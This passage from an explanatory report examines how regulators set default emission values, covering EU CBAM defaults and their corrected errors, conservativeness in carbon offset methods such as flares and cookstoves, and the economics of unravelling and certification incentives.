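| 1.5 | 1.5, verified | 1.5, verified | 1.5, verified |
| 2.3 | 2.2, default | 2.3, verified | 2.3, verified |
| 2.5 | 2.2, default | 2.4, default | 2.5, verified |
| 2.7 | 2.2, default | 2.4, default | 2.6, default |

This example assumes a certificate price of about 75 euros, close to the first official price of 75.36 euros, which the Commission published in April 2026. For the plant at 1.5 tonnes, the default would require 7,000 more certificates in 2026 than the verified figure, costing 525,000 euros, so verification is worthwhile immediately. For the plant at 2.3, verification would add 1,000 certificates in 2026, so the importer has no reason to ask for it that year. In 2027 verification would save 1,000 certificates, or 75,000 euros, and be worthwhile if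 it cost less than that. For the plant at 2.5, the same saving comes in 2028. Verification never saves certificates for the dirtiest plant, because its real emissions exceed the default even with the full mark-up.

Exports from the four plants cause a total of 90,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Their importers declare 81,000 tonnes for 2026, 86,000 for 2027 and 89,000 from 2028. So the default is not conservative in 2026, although the recitals call for an approach that does not underestimate emissions. The phase-in allows some underreporting at first to give firms time to prepare.

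The result depends heavily on the starting value. If the Commission had used a 90th percentile of 2.4 instead of the average of 2.0, the default for 2026 would be 2.64. Importers buying from the plants at 2.3 and 2.5 would have reason to verify immediately, and those buying from the plant at 2.7 would have reason to do so in 2027, when the default rose to 2.88.

Verification is also less worthwhile when a plant sells little to the EU. If the plant that emits 1.5 tonnes per tonne of product sold only 100 tonnes to the EU in 2026, verification would save 70 certificates, worth 5,250 euros. This may not cover the cost of a verifier's visit, so the importer might keep using a default that overstates the plant's emissions by nearly half. The producer also measures the emissions while the importer saves the money, so the two must agree on how to share the savings.

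Choosing the default has another cost for producers that already pay a carbon price at home. An importer that declares actual emissions can deduct the price the producer paid, with evidence. An importer that uses a default value may deduct only the country's annual average price, if the Commission has published one. The Commission may set that average conservatively, which for a deduction presumably means low.

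### When a producer cannot get its data accepted

A mark-up encourages producers to measure their emissions only if they can get the figures verified. According to Maimele, verifiers must inspect a site in person every two years and may check remotely in between. Maimele also warns that South African firms and verification bodies lag behind what the EU expects. The European Commission (2026) published its guidance for verifiers and the bodies that accredit them on 24 August 2026, almost eight months after the levy took effect. A clean plant that cannot find a verifier faces the same charge as a dirty plant that chooses not to be verified.

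For imported electricity, the conditions for using real data were too strict. The default value is set as if the electricity came from fossil fuels, and importers could declare actual emissions only if they met several conditions, including ones on power contracts and grid congestion. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) concedes that these conditions "have proven very difficult to meet in practice", that the default may overstate emissions from countries with cleaner grids, and that the rules discourage trade in low-carbon power.

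Britain supplied 65% of the electricity declared between October 2023 and June 2025, and more than 60% of its generation in 2023 came from renewable or other low-carbon sources. Yet declared emissions for all countries totalled 86 million tonnes for 96 million megawatt-hours, or roughly 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which is about what a coal plant emits. Those declarations were unverified and may contain errors. Still, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to drop the congestion condition and switch the default to the average emissions of the whole grid, including renewables, which would be less cautious but more accurate.

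### Inputs of unknown origin

For many goods, most emissions occur before the final factory. A tube maker, for example, may emit little itself but buy steel coil from a blast furnace in another country. Under the rules, this input is a precursor, and the tube maker may combine verified emissions for its own process with a default value for the coil. If it does, it may not add verified figures for the materials that went into the coil, because the default already covers them, according to EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*.

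Mixing actual and default values can let firms understate their emissions. Suppose that, for each tonne of tube, a manufacturer emits 0.1 tonnes and uses one tonne of coil from a country whose default is 3.5. Ignoring mark-ups, each tonne of tube has 3.6 tonnes of embedded emissions. If coil of unknown origin had a default equal to a world average of, say, 2.2, the firm could claim to have lost track of its supplier and declare 2.3.

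The regulation gives a precursor of unknown origin the default value of the country with the highest emission intensity for that precursor, so withholding the country's name never reduces the bill. A firm that has honestly lost its purchase records pays the same as one that conceals them, which is harsh but easy to avoid by keeping invoices.

The value for an unknown origin is also stricter than the value for a country with unreliable data, because it uses the single highest emitter rather than the average of the ten highest. This is probably because a tube maker can usually find out where its steel came from, but an exporter cannot fix its country's statistics.

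The rule does not address firms that name the wrong country. A false invoice from a country with a default of 1.5 would lower the tube's calculated emissions to 1.6. To address this kind of problem, the Commission's December 2025 proposal would treat artificially rearranging supply chains to obtain a lower default as circumvention. It would also let the Commission demand additional evidence for products and countries with a high risk of abuse. Importers that declare actual emissions could also have to prove where and when the goods were made. When published, the proposal still needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council.

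### Errors in the tables

Trade groups and member states criticised the values before they took effect. The first draft appeared on 7 November 2025, less than two months before the levy began, and the Commission published a plan to correct it on 30 November. Fastmarkets reports complaints that values for primary aluminium from Brazil, Egypt, the US and several other countries were "very low in comparison to data from commercial providers". The Commission found that the energy statistics behind the steel values could contain errors, and that the model did not follow some goods through their whole supply chain, which could make the figures for certain stainless steels too low. It also found calculation errors affecting alloy grades, castings and forgings.

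According to McCloskey, steelmakers thought the default values too low, especially for China, while importers thought them too high, especially for Indonesia. Each side would gain from the change it wanted, since EU steelmakers compete with imports. The check against the 90th percentile, which could only raise values, favoured the steelmakers. The freight company Flexport's *2026 CBAM Update* (2026) estimates that defaults could push the levy on Indonesian hot-rolled coil as high as 580 euros a tonne. At 75.36 euros a certificate, that corresponds to about 7.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. The UK's default for one common type of hot-rolled coil is 3.468 tonnes, whatever its origin.

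The final regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 31 December 2025 and applied from the next day (Finnish Customs, *Implementing Regulation on determining default values for the CBAM into force*, 2026). It still contained mistakes, which the Commission did not correct until Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1740 of 20 July 2026. According to the recitals in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026), officials had made transcription errors while assembling the tables in a short time.

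The rows for stainless steel from Taiwan and for a type of steel from "other countries" contained wrong figures. Angola's entry for one kind of iron ore contained figures copied from the "other countries" table. Eight values were missing, including those for ferrochromium from Albania and Zimbabwe and ferronickel from New Caledonia. Importers of these goods had to use the "other countries" values, which the Commission says were at least as high as the missing ones. The omissions therefore cost some importers more but did not understate emissions. The errors also affected the anti-avoidance rule, because the values for two aluminium products of unknown origin did not match those of the highest-emitting country.

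The correction also removed the columns that showed the values with mark-ups added, because rounding could make them inconsistent. The CBAM registry, the Commission's database for declarations, will now calculate the mark-up from the total emissions figure.

The new values apply retroactively from the date the original regulation entered into force. No importer had yet paid anything based on the wrong figures, because sales of certificates for 2026 begin in February 2027 and the first declarations are due by 30 September 2027. However, importers may have agreed prices with suppliers during the seven months when the only official figures were wrong. A long interval between import and declaration makes errors in a default easier to correct, but it does not protect anyone who relied on the published number before the correction.

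The regulation requires the European Commission to carry out a general revision of the defaults and mark-ups by December 2027. The Commission has not yet done so. In August 2026 its *CBAM legislation and guidance* page listed the July correction as the only change to the regulation.

### How many importers used defaults

The only official figures so far come from the trial period, October 2023 to the end of 2025, when importers reported emissions every quarter but paid nothing. The European Commission's review, *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), puts the share of imports reported with actual values at 8–11% in the first three quarters. The share jumped to 46% in the third quarter of 2024 and reached 53% in the second quarter of 2025. For consignments above 1,000 tonnes, it rose from 25–31% to 90–93%.

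The Commission also says that 95% of importers bringing in more than 50 tonnes a year reported actual emissions in the third quarter of 2025, and it presents the increase as evidence that CBAM encourages monitoring worldwide. But the timing suggests that importers reported more actual values because the Commission restricted the use of defaults. Importers could use defaults without limit only for the first three quarterly reports. From the third quarter of 2024, they could use estimates only for complex goods, up to 20% of the embedded emissions, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes default values determining embedded emissions during CBAM transitional period* (2023). An importer that had tried and failed to get data could still tick a box marked "actual values not available". The share of actual values increased fourfold in the quarter when the restriction began,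 and nobody paid for emissions or faced a mark-up at that time.

Nobody had verified those values either. By late 2025 only 78 foreign plant operators had registered in the portal for sharing data with importers. The figures therefore show that large importers can get numbers from their suppliers when they have to, but they give much less information about how accurate those numbers are.

They are also a poor guide to 2026, because importers may now choose defaults freely, must pay for the emissions they declare and need a verifier if they use actual values. Official figures on that choice cannot appear until importers have filed their first declarations in 2027. The recitals to the default-value regulation suggest that many importers will use defaults at first.

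Plants' choices about whether to supply verified data will also affect the next set of defaults, because the Commission intends to revise them using data from the paying phase. Among the four steel plants in the example, only the cleanest has a reason to supply verified data for 2026. If the Commission based its new country average on that plant alone, the average would fall from 2.0 to 1.5, and the default would be only 1.95 after a 30% mark-up. The three dirtier plants would then have less reason to verify. To avoid this, the Commission would have to estimate the emissions of the plants that stayed on the default, using its model or other outside data.

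## Conservative estimates in carbon offset methods

A power station or an importer pays less if its reported emissions are too low. The owner of an offset project earns more if its reported reductions are too high, so a cautious estimate often has to err in the other direction. With leakage taken into account, the number of credits is:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Leakage is the emissions that a project shifts elsewhere, such as when loggers shut out of one forest move to another. A higher baseline earns the project more credits, while higher project emissions or leakage earn it fewer. A conservative estimate is therefore low for an uncertain baseline and high for uncertain project emissions.

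Suppose that a project's baseline lies between 9,000 and 11,000 tonnes and its own emissions between 1,000 and 2,000, with no leakage. The middle values give 10,000 − 1,500 = 8,500 credits. A cautious calculation uses the lowest baseline and the highest project emissions, which gives 7,000. A programme that followed the practice in emissions trading and used the highest value for both would issue 9,000 credits, 500 more than the middle estimate.

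It is harder to see whether a high or low value is conservative for figures deeper in the calculation. An efficient old stove burned little wood, so a cautious estimate of its efficiency is high, whereas a cautious estimate for the new stove is low. More gas flowing into a flare raises the baseline, because all of it would otherwise have escaped, but it also raises project emissions, because some passes through unburned. The effect on the baseline is larger, so the cautious figure for gas flow is low. Anyone who sets a default has to work out how it affects the final number of credits before calling it conservative.

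### How much caution the rules require

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), created by the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, let industrialised countries meet part of their emissions targets with credits from projects in developing countries. Its rules required developers to set baselines transparently and conservatively and to account for uncertainty, but did not specify how conservative a baseline had to be.

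The CDM's successor, set up under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, also requires baselines to be below business as usual, the emissions expected if nothing changed. Its standards require methods to account for uncertainty in baseline emissions, and projects to report how uncertain their parameters are. Both requirements appear in the cover note to *Fraction of non-renewable biomass*, a draft by the mechanism's expert panel, published by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC).

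*Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) uses "conservative" to mean more likely to under-credit than to over-credit. By that definition, an estimate that errs on the safe side 51% of the time would qualify. In its guidance for emissions trading, the European Commission aims for estimates that do so 95% of the time.

The Kyoto Protocol's rules for national inventories fell between the two. Industrialised countries had to submit an inventory of their emissions every year. If part of an inventory was missing or badly prepared, and the country did not correct it, a team of expert reviewers could substitute an estimate of its own. The reviewers then multiplied the estimate by a conservativeness factor from a table that the protocol's member countries had adopted in 2005:

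| Uncertainty of the estimate | Factor where a low figure is cautious | Factor where a high figure is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 10–30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 30–50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 50–100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

The table needed two columns because a high estimate helped a country in the base year but hurt it in the years when it had to meet its target. Each target was a percentage of emissions in the base year, usually 1990. If the reviewers estimated a missing source at 1 million tonnes with an uncertainty of 40%, they would enter 890,000 tonnes for 1990 and 1.12 million for a target year.

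The factors match the 25th and 75th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve with no values below zero. An adjusted figure should therefore be conservative about three times in four. Even the 37% increase in the bottom row, for estimates that could be wrong by more than their own value, leaves about a one-in-four chance of understating the emissions.

### Deductions for uncertain samples

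Many offset projects are too scattered to measure in full, so developers survey a sample. Under the CDM's sampling rules, small projects need 90% confidence that the estimate lies within 10% of the true value. A developer that misses this target can survey more households or use the lower end of the confidence interval.

Suppose a developer visits 50 homes and finds 40 using the stove it supplied. The estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. That exceeds the limit of a tenth of the estimate, or 8 points, so the developer must either visit more homes or claim about 71%. If it visits 100 homes and finds 80 stoves in use, the margin shrinks to under 7 points and it may claim the full 80%.

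Verra, which runs the largest voluntary offset programme, has used the same kind of threshold. Version 3 of its standard required a deduction once the 90% confidence interval was wider than 20% of the estimate, or 10% on either side. Projects within the threshold took no deduction for their remaining uncertainty.

Igor Shishlov and Valentin Bellassen reviewed the CDM's general guidelines and its ten most-used methods in 2016. They found that the guidelines did not deal systematically with the trade-off between the accuracy and the cost of monitoring, and gave developers limited reason to reduce uncertainty. Some individual methods did better, either by cutting credits as uncertainty grew or by letting the developer choose between measuring a quantity and accepting a conservative default. Shishlov and Bellassen recommended a common uncertainty standard.

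Such a standard would still have covered only part of the problem, because a confidence interval accounts for the error from surveying a small number of people but not the error from untruthful answers. If households falsely report using the new stove because they think the surveyor wants to hear it, a survey of 10,000 homes gives a precise but wrong estimate, and no deduction is applied. Similarly, a thousand test runs of an AI model with a poor prompt would give a precise but misleading estimate of its capabilities.

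### The default for an unmeasured flare

Rotting waste in a landfill gives off methane. An offset project can collect the gas and burn it in a flare, which turns most of the methane into carbon dioxide, a much weaker greenhouse gas. The project's credits depend on how much methane the flare destroys. Measuring this requires analysing the exhaust, so under the rules projects may use a default value instead.

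The CDM's rule is in UNFCCC's *Project emissions from flaring*, whose version 3.0 took effect on 28 March 2019. The Article 6.4 mechanism has its own tool with the same title and nearly the same rule. Its Supervisory Body adopted that tool at a meeting on 29 and 30 October 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Nineteenth meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2025). The secretariat published the adopted text, *Project emissions from flaring* (2025), on 4 November.

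In the draft of *Project emissions from flaring* that the expert panel recommended for adoption, the operator works out the efficiency separately for every minute of the year. Suppose that a project captures 100 tonnes of methane, all of which would otherwise have escaped. One tonne of methane warms the climate as much as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the baseline is 2,800 tonnes. The default levels then give these results if the same conditions hold all year:

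| Type of flare and evidence for the minute | Share of methane assumed destroyed | Credits for 100 t of methane |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed; flame detected; temperature and gas flow within the manufacturer's range | 90% | 2,520 |
| The same, but with a low chamber (2 to 10 times as high as it is wide) | 80% | 2,240 |
| Open; flame detected | 50% | 1,400 |
| Any flare with no flame detected, or an enclosed flare outside the manufacturer's range | 0% | 0 |

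An older version of the CDM tool had more levels for enclosed flares, including a middle level for flares that ran hot but outside their specifications. Neither of the newer tools has a middle level, so an enclosed flare that goes outside its specifications for a minute now earns no credit for that minute, although it is probably still destroying much of the methane.

The operator can therefore use the default without knowing how efficient the flare is, but must show with a detector that it is burning and with instruments that it is running as its maker intended. Read literally, the rule treats a broken flame detector the same as a flame that has gone out. If the detector fails for a week while gas flows steadily, the operator has to treat the week as one without a flare, and the project loses about 48 of its 2,520 credits, the share for 10,080 of the year's 525,600 minutes. By contrast,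 an EU power station that loses its chimney readings receives substitute values based on its own past data.

Operators of enclosed flares may measure the efficiency instead. They can analyse the exhaust continuously and use the result unadjusted, or have an accredited body test the flare at least twice a year, at least six months apart, and subtract 5 percentage points from the average. With a tested average of 98%, the project would claim 93% and earn 2,604 credits, 84 more than under the default. With an average of 93%, it would claim 88% and earn 2,464 credits, 56 fewer than under the default.

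The treatment of missing data weakens this arrangement somewhat. If an operator has chosen measurement and the data go missing, it may use the 90% default, provided its project documents specified this in advance. The operator entitled to 88% then earns more credits by losing a test result than by keeping it. The default is conservative only for flares that perform well, but the rule applies it regardless of performance. Setting the fallback at the lower of 90% and the flare's last measured value would fix this.

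In its slides, the UNFCCC said the proposed CDM revision, which introduced both the fallback and the 5-point deduction, would streamline the tool and make it easier to use. The expert panel later claimed, in its comparison with the CDM tool, that the older text had not considered uncertainty in its default or measured values. That is a little harsh, since the 2019 version already subtracted the 5 points. The new draft adds general guidance on how to calculate and include uncertainty.

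Operators of open flares must use the 50% figure and cannot substitute their own measurements, presumably because exhaust from an open flame disperses before anyone can sample it properly. An operator that believes its flare does better can only replace it with an enclosed one.

The rule has spread beyond the UN mechanisms to India, where the Bureau of Energy Efficiency has written the same minute-by-minute calculation into the country's domestic offset scheme. The Article 6.4 version accompanies the mechanism's first approved method, for landfill gas, and Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* reports that developers could submit new projects from January 2026. The panel opened its draft of the flaring tool to public comment in September 2025 and received no comments.

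### Cookstove credits

Defaults for cookstoves have attracted far more attention, because developers used them to claim reductions that mostly did not happen. About 2.4 billion people cook with smoky solid fuels or kerosene. Cookstove projects distribute stoves that burn less wood or use a cleaner fuel, and sell credits for the emissions avoided. By May 2023 they had generated about 79 million credits on the voluntary market, where companies buy offsets without being legally required to.

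Trees take up carbon dioxide as they regrow, so burning wood adds to the atmosphere only when people cut more than grows back. Projects may therefore claim credits only for the non-renewable share of the wood they save. In a simplified form:

credits = wood saved × non-renewable share × CO2 per tonne of wood

The share is hard to establish because it depends on forest growth and on how much wood other people collect in the area. If a project saves 1,000 tonnes of wood, and burning a tonne releases about 1.75 tonnes of CO2, the project earns about 1,520 credits with an assumed share of 87% and about 510 with a share of 29%.

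Gill-Wiehl and colleagues tested such assumptions on 51 projects in 25 countries, which together accounted for 40% of the credits issued under the five methods they studied. They included only projects whose published calculations they could reproduce exactly. They replaced each assumption with a value from the research literature, and for the most uncertain quantities they drew 10,000 random combinations from the published ranges. The projects had issued 26.7 million credits, but the recalculation supported about 2.9 million, so the sample was over-credited by a factor of 9.2 (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5).

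They also changed one assumption at a time, which shows where the excess came from. A figure below 1 means the projects' assumption gave them too few credits.

| Quantity | What the projects assumed | What the researchers used | Over-crediting from this alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-renewable share of wood | On average 3.0 times the published estimates | Estimates from a 2015 model | 1.7 |
| Wood needed to make charcoal | At least 4.8 tonnes per tonne of charcoal | Published emissions of charcoal itself | 1.5 |
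| Households using the new stove | 86% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Meals cooked on it | 98% | 52% | 1.4 |
| Fuel burned before and after | Defaults, surveys or tests | A plausible range per person | 1.4 |
| Meals still cooked on the old stove | 2% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Extra cooking once the stove is cheaper to run | Usually ignored | 22% reduction | 1.0 |
| Emissions per unit of fuel | Various defaults | A recent database | 0.6 |

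No single assumption explains a ninefold excess. Each project's estimate multiplies the non-renewable share, the number of stoves in use and the fuel each stove saves, so the errors compound when a developer overstates all three.

One cause was that, after older CDM defaults for the non-renewable share expired, developers could choose between accepting a fallback value of 30% and calculating a figure with a CDM tool. The tool tended to give higher numbers, and hardly anyone took the 30%. Better estimates had been in print for eight years, but every project in the sample used a higher figure. A conservative default has no effect if the party it is meant to restrain can replace it with a generous calculation.

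Another cause was an implicit default that filled in missing data on stove use with the most favourable assumption available. Under one CDM method, a surveyor could simply ask whether a household had used the new stove in the past week or month. If the answer was yes, the project earned credits as though the family had cooked on it all the time for the next one or two years, with a discount if the family reported also using the old stove. Gold Standard, a large offset registry, responded to weak surveys in 2017 by capping the share of stoves a developer could claim to be in use, with a lower cap for less rigorous surveys. But none of the permitted surveys was designed to stop people from giving the answer they thought the surveyor wanted.

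Some defaults had been wrong for years. The methods assumed that making a tonne of charcoal took 6 tonnes of firewood until a CDM panel lowered the figure to 4 in 2022. They also assumed that a traditional wood stove delivers 10% of the fuel's heat to the pot, which the panel raised to 15%. If the new stove delivers 30%, this change cuts the assumed fuel saving from two thirds to half. Both old values inflated the baseline, whereas a conservative rule would have kept it low.

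The CDM methods also contained one accidental safeguard. An early agreement barred credits for reduced deforestation, so the methods calculated baseline emissions as if families would have burned fossil fuels. Fossil fuels release less carbon dioxide than wood for the same heat, so this assumption lowered the number of credits. Projects under those methods were still among the most over-credited, because generous assumptions elsewhere outweighed this conservative one.

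Projects that metered fuel or tracked its sale came closest to the researchers' estimates and were over-credited by a factor of 1.5. Firewood projects under the CDM method with the weakest surveys were over-credited by a factor of 23.5. The comparison favours measurement, but the sample included only three metered projects, none of which had yet issued credits, and the interval for the firewood projects runs from 0 to 49.3. The researchers also left the metered usage data uncorrected, which is reasonable but means the study's design accounts for part of the result.

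The overall figure depends on whether usage rates from trials elsewhere apply to projects that earn money from use. A developer paid per stove has some reason to repair stoves and remind families to use them, which a research trial may lack. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues argue that the trials covered very similar projects. They also argue that their estimate of the excess is, if anything, too low, because they made little or no correction for leakage or for stoves that families would have bought anyway. Underestimating the excess is the cautious choice for critics of over-crediting.

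The study recommended that carbon finance go first to metered projects that switch households to clean fuels. Practitioners disputed this recommendation more than the finding of over-crediting. *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting* (Roth, Masera and colleagues, 2024), an opinion piece by people who run or study stove projects, agreed that many projects were over-crediting and that the approved methods urgently needed improvement. As the title suggests, the writers feared that a shift to the cleanest fuels would leave out the people least able to pay for them.

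### New values for non-renewable wood

UNFCCC's *Development of default values for fraction of non-renewable biomass* records that the CDM's Executive Board had already asked for accurate values for each region. The CDM later approved national and regional figures from a model of forest growth and fuelwood demand. The Article 6.4 mechanism adopted them in UNFCCC's *Fraction of non-renewable biomass* (2026), in force since 21 May 2026. The regional defaults are 18% for Asia, 32% for Latin America and 40% for sub-Saharan Africa. National defaults range from 0% for Guyana to 65% for Mauritania, with 7% for India, 29% for Kenya and 51% for Tanzania.

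These figures show that the old fallback of 30% was conservative only in some places. It was less than two thirds of the new value for Tanzania, but Indian developers who used it would still have claimed more than four times what the new value for India supports. A single default is conservative for every member of a varied group only if it is set at the group's lowest value, which here is zero.

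The tool lists a national value of 39% for Bangladesh, but it also lists local values of 72% for Chittagong and 0% for Dhaka, which brings back the problem of choice. If developers could choose between national and local values, those in Chittagong would use 72% and those in Dhaka would use 39%, and together they would claim too much. The tool prevents this by requiring each crediting method to state which level applies, according to the fuel. Local values suit firewood that people gather on foot, and national values suit charcoal, which traders move over long distances.

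The new figures are central estimates with no safety margin. The tool puts their uncertainty at 30% of each value, at a 95% confidence level, but how to account for it is left to each crediting method. For Kenya, the range is about 20% to 38%. Using the lower end would give the project that saved 1,000 tonnes of wood about 355 credits instead of 510. The 30% is provisional, since the expert panel set it by judgement, without a formal analysis of the model.

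The evidence for the new defaults is also not fully independent of the evidence against the old ones. The new defaults rest mostly on a 2024 report by Robert Bailis and Adrian Ghilardi, two of the four researchers who produced the 2015 estimates that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues used as their benchmark. An error common to the report and the estimates would make the old values look worse than they were and the new ones look better. The overlap affects only the part of the ninefold excess that comes from the non-renewable share.

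During the public consultation, several commenters said that the proposed values for Kenya, Rwanda and India were too low because those countries were losing forest faster than the figures implied. The panel replied that a stove project reduces only the demand for fuelwood. If farmers later clear the same land for crops, the saved wood burns or rots anyway, so the stove has prevented no emissions.

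Researchers from the Columbia University and UC Berkeley Carbon Trading Project objected from the other side, warning that letting projects keep older defaults during a transition would prolong over-crediting. This is true of the expired values but not of the latest CDM figures, which are identical to the national and regional ones in the new tool.

The company Value Network Ventures argued that fixed defaults could systematically underestimate the non-renewable share in countries with growing populations and cities. It asked the panel to let developers run the model with local data where that would be more accurate. The panel answered that the model already projects such changes over the decade to 2030, and that the version with user-defined scenarios was still under development and might not give predictable, traceable results. It did not rule out later revisions, and it invited governments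 and others to propose better figures.

The Supervisory Body adopted the tool but asked for more country-level values, according to Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 authority adopts new clean cooking fNRB tool* (2026). Some Pacific island states still have no default. The current values can support credits only for reductions up to the end of 2029, and the tool expires in May 2029 unless the Supervisory Body renews or replaces it. The expiry date forces a review, whereas no one reviewed the old charcoal figure until long after it had become inaccurate.

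## How a default changes the incentive to measure

Cookstove developers passed over the 30% fallback because their own calculations earned more credits. Importers of high-emission steel can skip verification when the CBAM default costs them less. In both cases the firm compares the default with what a measurement would show. A firm that pays for its emissions gains from measuring when:

default − true emissions > cost of proof

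All three are in the same unit. The regulator directly sets only the default, so the level of the default largely determines which firms measure.

### Why silence can count against a firm

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the underlying argument in 1981. It concerns sellers who know more than their customers about the quality of their goods and can prove that quality. If customers assume that a seller without proof has average goods, every seller with better goods gains by providing proof. The sellers who stay silent then have average or worse goods, so customers lower their estimate, and the best of the remaining sellers now gain by providing proof too. This process, known as unravelling, continues until only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain from proof. Customers who foresee this can treat silence as a sign of the worst quality from the start.

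The argument holds only if proof is cheap. Proof benefits a seller only by distinguishing it from slightly worse sellers, so if proof costs more than that benefit, unravelling stops partway. Customers must also be sceptical, because if they assume that silence means average quality, sellers of bad goods can safely stay silent.

Proof of low emissions must also be hard to fake. *Certified Gaslighting*, by the campaign group Earthworks, reports that almost 40% of US gas now carries a certificate from a third-party company, which producers use to claim lower methane emissions. It also reports that the monitors at well sites regularly miss pollution events. Earthworks opposes the expansion of gas production, so its account is partisan. But if it is right, buyers can learn little from a certificate about which producers emit less methane, and they have no reason to pay less for uncertified gas.

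A less obvious condition is that customers must know the silent seller has something to reveal. In later models without this assumption, some sellers with bad news stay silent because customers cannot tell them from sellers who know nothing. A running power station always has emissions to report, whereas an AI developer that has run no tests may not know what its model can do.

### Ten producers and two kinds of default

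*Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2023) shows that unravelling can also work through a carbon tax. In its model, the regulator knows an industry's total emissions but not each firm's share. Each firm can certify its emissions and pay tax on them, or pay tax based on the average emissions rate of the firms that have not certified. When relatively clean firms certify, the average for the rest rises. The regulator can calculate the new average by subtracting the certified emissions from the known total.

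An invented example shows how much the incentive to measure depends on the reset. Ten producers each make one unit of the same good. The first emits 1 tonne, the second 2, and so on up to 10. Together they emit 55 tonnes, an average of 5.5. Proving its emissions costs each producer the equivalent of 0.4 tonnes.

If the regulator fixes the default at 5.5 tonnes, producer 5 certifies, because its 5 tonnes plus the 0.4 cost of proof is less than 5.5. The four cleaner producers also certify. Producer 6 would pay 6.4 with proof, so it accepts the default, as do the four dirtier producers. Those five emit 40 tonnes and pay for 27.5, so the regulator undercharges them by 12.5 tonnes every year, because the default stays fixed.

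If the regulator instead resets the default each year to the average of the producers that have not yet certified, the sequence is:

| Year | Default | Producers that certify | Producers left on the default | Tonnes charged, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 and 7 | 8 to 10 | 52 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 and 10 | 54 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 9 | 10 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 10 | none | 10 | 55 |

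Producer 10 never certifies, but by the fifth year it pays for its true emissions. A default fixed at 10 would have led the same nine producers to certify in the first year. Raising the default gradually gives them time to arrange proof, but leaves 17 tonnes uncharged over four years.

The process stops earlier when proof costs more. The default is always halfway between 10 and the emissions of the cleanest producer still on it, so that producer certifies only if its emissions are below 10 minus twice the cost of proof, measured in tonnes. If proof costs as much as the charge on 1 tonne, producers 8, 9 and 10 stay on a default of 9. If it costs twice that, producers 6 to 10 stay on a default of 8. Together those five still pay for the 40 tonnes they emit, but producer 6 pays for 2 tonnes too many and producer 10 for 2 too few.

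Cicala and colleagues prove that the yearly reset of the default settles at a single outcome if prices stay fixed and the gap between the cleanest remaining firm and the average of all remaining firms keeps shrinking. In the example, the gap falls from 4.5 to 2, 1 and 0.5. Unravelling is fastest when a few firms cause most of the pollution. If producer 10 emitted 100 tonnes, the first default would be 14.5 tonnes and the other nine producers would certify immediately.

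The example assumes that producers know their emissions before they pay for proof. The result changes for a producer that knows only that it is equally likely to be any of the ten, a case outside the model of Cicala and colleagues. Of the producers here, this one is the closest to an AI developer deciding whether to run an evaluation. Suppose the default is 5.5 and the producer may keep a bad result private. Measuring saves it 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 or 0.5 tonnes in the five good cases and nothing in the others. The average saving of 1.25 tonnes exceeds the cost of 0.4, so the producer measures. If it must report whatever it finds, the good and bad results cancel out and the expected saving is zero, so it does not measure. With a default of 10, the average saving is 4.5 tonnes even if it must report everything. A rule that requires firms to disclose every result therefore needs a default well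 above the average, or it will discourage them from testing.

### What measurement is worth

Cicala and colleagues applied their method to methane from oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. In one sample, 15% of sites caused 70% of the emissions. The researchers estimate that about 65% of sites would certify in the first round.

For wells drilled in 2019, a tax per barrel set at the average emission rate would cut methane by only about 4%, because an operator that fixes a leak still pays the same tax on each barrel. A tax on measured emissions would cut methane by about 80% in the main approximation, or roughly 54% in a more exact calculation that needs further assumptions about costs. The estimated net benefit of the emissions tax is about 1.2 billion dollars for one year's wells, before the cost of certification. All of these figures come from a model, since no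 government had tried the scheme.

Firms can also certify too much. In the example, producer 9 spends 0.4 tonnes on proof to save 0.5 in tax, and producer 10 then pays 0.5 more. Unless production moves to cleaner firms or somebody emits less, society pays for the proof and gains nothing. Cicala and colleagues conclude that the regulator should charge a certification fee equal to the tax that the last firm to certify saves by doing so. This result assumes that the regulator knows total emissions, so the uncertified firms together pay the right amount. A regulator that did not know the total would also learn something from each certificate.

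International trade weakens the mechanism, because a government can tax only the goods that cross its border. In a model of Brazilian steel sales to the mostly rich countries of the OECD, clean plants certify and export, while dirtier plants expand to supply other customers. If the importing countries limit how many plants may certify, they achieve nearly three quarters of the gains of a global carbon tax. Without a limit, certification does slightly worse than an ordinary border levy.

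### The graded rule for US power plants

Unlike the EU formula for chimney monitors, US rules raise the substitute value as gaps in the data become longer or more frequent. Part 75 of Title 40 of the federal regulations requires coal-fired power plants to continuously measure sulphur dioxide (SO2), nitrogen oxides (NOx), CO2 and the flow of flue gas. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the data to decide whether plants comply with several trading programmes, including the Acid Rain Program, which caps SO2.

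Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator must substitute data for any hour in which a unit burns fuel and its certified monitor does not record a valid, quality-assured reading, unless a certified backup monitor supplies one. A running monitor can still produce invalid data, for instance if the operator has missed a required quality test.

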